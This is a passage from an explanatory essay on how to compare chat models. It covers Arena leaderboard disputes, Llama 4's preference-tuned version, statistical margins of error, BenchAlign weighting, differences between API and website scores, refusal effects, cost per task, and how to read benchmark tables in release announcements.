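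LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this (the site was then called LMArena). It points out that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose, and that the ratings of the two identical copies are within each other's margins of error. By its own estimate, a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise a 50% win rate to less than 52%. LMArena is more convincing on this point, since new votes do reduce the effect of luck. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

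LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This argument holds only if the version voters like best is also the most useful, and the Llama 4 episode shows why it may not be.

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick credited an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard. In April 2025, LMArena announced that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which, according to The Decoder (2025), it consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emojis. LMArena then tested the downloadable version. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind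 in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, and quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

The votes for the experimental version were real, and people may have enjoyed its answers. But two versions of the same model received very different ratings, and the most visible difference between them was the style of their answers. A buyer who relied on the experimental version's rating would also have received a different version.

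Developers can also train for the leaderboard. Of the Arena prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January 2025, so training on recent data is good preparation for the next month. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports an experiment in which training on Arena data improved scores on Arena-Hard but not on MMLU. LMArena fairly objects that the experiment used an LLM judge rather than human votes.

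### One ranking for many voters

A preference rating also averages over people who may want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed separate rankings for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena, and compared each with the ranking from all voters. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04, effectively zero, with the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers conclude that a single ranking fails most users.

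There are too few votes per person to support such a strong conclusion. These voters sent 59 different prompts on average, and the votes covered 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical person's votes. A model that someone prefers 60% of the time still has a 46% chance of winning three or fewer of six votes. The two averages also come from the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 can't be due to taste. Elo moves a rating by at most 32 points per vote, whereas the Bradley–Terry model can place a model that happened to win all of its few votes far above the rest. Separating taste from luck would require checking whether half of a person's votes predict the other half.

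People still disagree about which answer is better. When two MT-Bench voters judged the same pair of answers and neither called it a tie, they chose different winners 19% of the time. Dettmers and colleagues also found only moderate agreement between human and GPT-4 rankings.

Averaging over such disagreement can hide differences. If half the voters choose A over B 80% of the time, and the other half choose B over A 80% of the time, the two models get equal ratings, although every voter sees a clear difference. This may partly explain why Arena's ratings predict results too close to even between related models. Two versions of one model share many traits that divide voters, so votes between them depend on their remaining differences. For example, the ratings gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. As *Similar Models, Broken Odds*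 notes, Arena's data can't show whether differences between voters cause this, or whether nearly identical answers are easier to compare.

### Checking whether the answer is right

A test can get around the problem of presentation by checking something that presentation doesn't change, such as whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. JudgeBench, another of the tests that Norman and colleagues gave their 21 judges, does this for judges. It has 350 items, mostly from fields such as mathematics and coding, and its labels record which answer is objectively correct instead of which one people liked. The judges are themselves chat models, so the results also show how far apart chat models can be on the two kinds of question:

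| Judge | Agreement with people's preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement with the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B predict people's preferences on MT-Bench almost equally well, but they are 29 points apart at recognizing the correct answer on JudgeBench, where guessing would get about half right. Across all 21 judges, the range of kappa was 4.5 times as wide on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Much of that difference is probably due to disagreement among the MT-Bench voters, which keeps even an ideal judge below about 89% agreement with them.

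An LLM judge that agrees well with human votes may therefore still miss a confident mistake. Preference tests also don't always show the larger gaps, since strong and weak models can separate more clearly when labels are based on what is true rather than on what people like.

However, JudgeBench tests how well a model recognizes a good answer, not how well it writes one. Checking outcomes also works only for requests with a verifiable result. Expert graders can extend the approach to medical advice or a legal draft, where a layperson might miss a serious error, but they are expensive, and they will also disagree about how good a bedtime story is.

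## How to compare chat models

Someone comparing two chat models often has a short-answer benchmark score for each and a set of votes between them. In an invented example, model A scores 88.0% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions and model B scores 88.6%, but people prefer A's answer in 60% of 400 blind votes, with no ties.

### Two margins of error

Both results depend partly on luck, because other questions of the same kind or other voters would have given slightly different figures. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

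$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On MMLU, the margin of error is about half a point for each model's score and about 0.75 points for the difference between them, so chance could explain B's lead of 0.6 points.

That calculation treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the test, the margin is approximately

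$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Suppose B alone is right on 462 questions and A alone on 378. Then $d$ is 6% and the margin is 0.41 points, so B's lead is probably real. The same lead would stop being significant if $d$ rose above about 13%. Someone who has only the two published percentages can't tell whether $d$ is above or below that level.

B's lead is tiny, even if it is real. B answers six more questions per thousand correctly, or 84 more on the whole test, while Gema and colleagues' estimated error rate implies that about 900 MMLU questions are faulty.

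If the 400 votes are independent, the margin of error is 4.8 points, so A's true win rate is probably between 55% and 65%. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of 36 to 106 points. If 40 people cast ten votes each, and each person's votes have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.1}$, to 6.6 points, which still leaves A ahead.

So B is at most marginally better than A at questions like MMLU's, while people like these voters prefer A's answers on prompts like theirs. The votes and the MMLU scores don't show whether A's answers are more accurate or voters only prefer their style.

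### Why a tie on one test doesn't predict a tie on the other

Chat models with the same score can still differ a lot in qualities the test doesn't measure. The margin of error doesn't account for these differences, because it only estimates how much a score might vary with a different sample of questions.

The straight-line model from the discussion of restricted range, $y = rx + e$, gives an idea of how much. If two models have the same benchmark score $x$, their ratings differ only in $e$, the part that the benchmark doesn't predict. The difference between their ratings then has a standard deviation of

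$$\sqrt{2(1 - r^2)}$$

times that of ratings in general. A correlation of 0.8 would be a good result for a short-answer benchmark, and it gives 0.85. If ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the gap between two models with identical benchmark scores has one of 85. Assuming a normal distribution, about 40% of such pairs would be at least 70 points apart, which corresponds to a 60% win rate. A's victory with voters is therefore quite ordinary for two models that are level on MMLU, and neither test has to be wrong.

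Conversely, models that split the votes evenly may be far apart on MMLU. An even split may also just mean that there were too few votes to show a difference. If each model had won 200 of the 400, the true win rate could still be anywhere from 45% to 55%.

### Choosing between training runs

A developer often has to choose between versions of one model that differ in their training data or settings. Short-answer tests are good for part of this job. They take little enough compute to run on every version, and the developer has the individual answers, so they can make the more precise question-by-question comparison. If a model's MMLU score drops three points after a round of conversational training, either the model has lost knowledge or it has stopped writing answers in the form the scoring program expects. The developer can usually tell which by reading some of the answers newly marked wrong.

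The margins above apply to two finished models, but a developer usually wants to know which training recipe is better. Repeating the same training with a different random start gives a slightly different model. Suppose the MMLU scores of such repeats have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, another invented figure. Single runs of two equally good recipes would then differ by up to about 1.1 points in 95% of cases, so B's 0.6-point lead would be no reason to prefer B's recipe. To account for this variation, the developer could train several models with each recipe, since adding questions to the benchmark wouldn't help.

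A developer also can't tell from a short-answer score which version of a model is better to talk to. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, most models did better with voters while their benchmark scores barely changed. To find out which version is better, the developer needs written answers to realistic prompts and someone to judge them.

It might be possible to get more out of the old questions by giving some of them more weight. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with a method they call BenchAlign. They took public results for 4,576 open models, of which 4,364 had complete data, on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but not ARC, HellaSwag or the original MMLU. Each question $m$ gets a weight $w_m$, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its results:

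$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

Here $x_{i,m}$ is model $i$'s result on question $m$. To find the weights, the method goes through pairs of models in which $i$ should rank above $j$ and keeps the total of this penalty as low as possible:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

If $i$ is ahead by 2, the penalty is 0.13. If it is behind by 2, the penalty is 2.13.

The weights had to reproduce rankings that came from reward models, not from people. Developers train a reward model on preference data to score answers. Here, reward models scored each chat model's answers to the prompts in IFEval, which the researchers had left out of the five benchmarks. The researchers learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on the larger ones. The table shows the rank correlation with two helpfulness rankings, each from a different reward model.

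| How the benchmark results were combined | ArmoRM | GPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Best single task of 52 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Learned weights | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Both figures for the plain average are indistinguishable from zero. Sorting the largest open models by average score would have shown almost nothing about which ones these reward models rated helpful. Restricted range can't be the whole explanation, since weighting the same answers differently gave 0.71, which means the plain average discarded useful information in the results.

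In the other column, which uses the second reward model, 21,065 learned weights did barely better than one well-chosen task. Reward models can also share the weaknesses of LLM judges, so a high correlation with a reward model's scores doesn't show that people would agree.

The method also needs data on about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues could identify the right twenty only in hindsight. They acknowledge that someone who already has a reliable preference ranking may not need a new benchmark. The method could suit a laboratory with thousands of old models and votes on them, but a team with two training runs to compare can't use it.

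### Choosing a model for an organization

An organization can use short-answer scores to draw up a shortlist of chat models. A model that is 20 points behind on a hard test of a subject is unlikely to be the best choice for work in that subject. But the scores are a poor way to choose among the shortlisted models, and they can be misleading even as a guide to knowledge.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for checking them. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool takes about five seconds to find the closest items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. Changing the request from programming in Python to programming in Go sharply reduces the number of relevant items, so a high score for "programming" may mostly measure skill in Python. Of the top 20 results, 89% were relevant for school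 and professional subjects, but only 56% were relevant for concrete requests, such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contain few items of that kind.

Models can rank very differently on two tests of the same subject, even when both use short answers. The top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on HellaSwag items about the same religion. An organization that cares about a subject should therefore look at more than one test of it.

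The published score may also be for a different product. Wang and colleagues found in September 2026 that the seven chatbot systems they tested scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat websites than through the API. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For comparison, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API.

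Whether models are tested through the API or the website can change which one looks better. On WinoGrande, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower on the website (88.3% to 89.0%). Across all nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and website scores averaged 0.52.

Nobody outside the companies knows the cause. The websites add hidden instructions to each conversation, but when the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these to their API requests, the average gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (This figure is larger because it ignores the direction of each gap.) They also turned off memory and web search, or asked the model not to search where they couldn't turn search off, so the results don't show how well the websites do with their usual tools. An organization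 whose staff will use the website should test there, with the settings they will have. One that will build a model into its own software should test through the API, with its own instructions.

Refusals are the third complication. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 block or divert some requests about sensitive subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an outside test in which the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, ranking second. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56%, ranking 94th. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results in which other Claude models take over when the main model refuses. This happened on 74% of SRE Bench tasks, and counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. On a legal research test, the score falls by only about one point. A biology laboratory should therefore give refusals more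 weight than a law firm does when reading the same model's scores.

Price also matters, and it depends on how many tokens a model uses per task as well as the price per token. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the same score on its index, which combines several benchmarks. At launch, Argon cost $1.99 per task and Astra $3.26, even though Argon used 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. When Argon's introductory discount ends, it will cost $3.98 per task, more than Astra.

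### What the alternatives cost and miss

The cheapest improvement on multiple choice is answer matching, in which a model grades each answer against a reference answer. It costs about the same as multiple choice, and it agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Developers already use it. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how Gemini graded answers to the nine theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad against the official solutions. A firm could do the same with questions its staff have already answered, such as which clause of a contract covers late delivery. Answer matching needs a reference answer for every question, and it gives no credit for clarity.

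A rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns each mark, can cover clarity. WildBench's checklists work in a similar way. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) had people and models rate answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. When one prompt asked how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one answer gave two quick suggestions and another gave seven tips with explanations. A voter can only pick one of them, but a rater using a rubric can record that the second is more complete and the first more concise. The organization can then decide which it needs.

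Two human ratings of each answer on all five criteria cost $0.76, so rating 500 answers would have cost about $380 before platform fees. A model can rate answers more cheaply, but its marks for single answers are less reliable. GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of two groups of human raters at 0.56 and 0.66 on individual answers, and at 0.90 and 0.85 on averages over whole sets of prompts. The raters disagreed most about conciseness and understandability, and the models gave most answers full marks for understandability. A rubric can also omit qualities its writers didn't think of, and crowd workers may not notice mistakes that take expertise to spot.

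Expert grading deals with that last problem. The best-known example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, experienced professionals compare a model's report with one by another professional and choose the better one. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the occupations. In one task, investment bankers had to map the competitors in last-mile delivery.

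Having experts grade models' reports comes much closer to measuring what an employer wants to know, but it is expensive. If an expert needs half an hour per report and charges $100 an hour (invented figures), grading 200 reports costs $10,000. At Zhang and colleagues' rates, two crowd workers would rate 200 answers for $152. These tasks also end with a finished document, so they don't test how a model handles follow-up questions or a user who changes their mind.

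For most organizations, the best test is probably a blind comparison on their own work. They can collect a few hundred real requests, run each through both models with the settings they plan to use, and remove the models' names. The people who will use the answers then choose between each pair, shown in random order. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, they need about 190 votes, excluding ties, and for 55% they need about 780. Few teams will collect that many, but such a small preference should rarely decide a purchase.

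The main requirement is staff time. At three minutes each, 190 comparisons take about nine and a half hours. The votes should come from many requests and several people, because repeated votes on a few requests add little information.

In-house votes have some of the faults of public ones. Voters may favor longer or better formatted answers, and a team can check for this with a method like style control or by looking separately at pairs of similar length. Voters can also miss mistakes, so someone should verify the facts in a sample of the answers. A win rate only compares models with each other, so it won't show whether both candidates are too unreliable for the job. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can beat its rivals while nobody knows whether it makes things up 1% of the time or 50%.

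### Reading a release announcement

The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, cover computer use, professional work, coding, science, health, security and alignment. The announcement does not include MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag, though it does include the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are unrelated to ARC. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists similar areas: reasoning, coding, agentic tasks, images and other media, and long documents.

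The older tests still make sense for base models. These models can't reliably follow the instructions in an agent task, but evaluators can score them from probabilities alone. Evaluators also still use ARC to compare smaller open models, as in the 2026 evaluation of EngGPT2. Announcements of finished chat models don't show how often the large companies still use these tests internally.

Of the tests in OpenAI's tables, GPQA Diamond is the most similar to MMLU. The table below compares it with three other tests for four of the six models.

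| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.5% | 56.4% | 52.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 52.6% | 19.1% |

All six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions according to insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). The best and worst are 3.4 points apart, or about seven questions. If their scores are treated as separate samples, that difference has a margin of error of 4.6 points, so a reader can't conclude from this test that any of the six is better than another.

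Newer, more practical tests don't always separate the models either. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.3 points behind Astra on DeepSWE and almost 39 points behind on Terminal-Bench, though both benchmarks test coding. A reader who writes software would need to find out which benchmark is more like their own work.

The notes under the tables matter as much as the scores. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level. Higher effort takes more computing time and usually costs more, so a customer on a cheaper setting may get worse results. OpenAI also ran its own models through the API or in its research environment, and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. All the Gemini scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* came from the app that customers use. An LLM grades HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI adjusts those scores for length so that longer answers have less of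 an advantage.

Readers should also check how many attempts a model had at each problem. In the Gemini 3 Deep Think evaluation, Google reports results on a set of physics problems as "pass@8", which normally means that a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. If attempts were independent, a model with a 20% chance of solving each problem in one attempt would score about 83% on this measure, but a user who asked only once would get a right answer 20% of the time.

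A benchmark's version can matter as much. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table, while Vals AI gives it 85.02% on version 2.1. On Artificial Analysis' index, Gemini 3.8 Flash is 2.5 points behind Astra in OpenAI's table, which uses version 4.1.1. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis put it 12 points behind, and Astra's score had dropped from 61.2 to 53. The most likely reason is a newer, harder version of the index, although the models' effort settings may also have differed.

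It helps to know who ran each test. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) says which results the company computed itself, such as Gemini's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and which came from an outside leaderboard, such as those on ARC-AGI-2. Outside results are harder for a company to inflate, but a model can rank high overall and still be weak at some tasks. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index and led on six of its ten tests. It ranked only seventh for coding among Arena's voters, and it scored 40% on a version of GDPval, compared with 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

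After Gemini 4 launched, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported that the model had impressive benchmark scores but that some people found it weaker in real use. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍), a fuller account of the original Bloomberg story, attributes the complaints to Google employees, who were disappointed by its coding and especially by its design of websites and apps. Other employees thought it equal to the best models, and Google called the criticism inaccurate. Anonymous impressions are weak evidence, but a higher benchmark score wouldn't refute them unless the benchmark tested web design. A company that needs web pages could have each model build some of them and ask its designers to choose without knowing which model made which.
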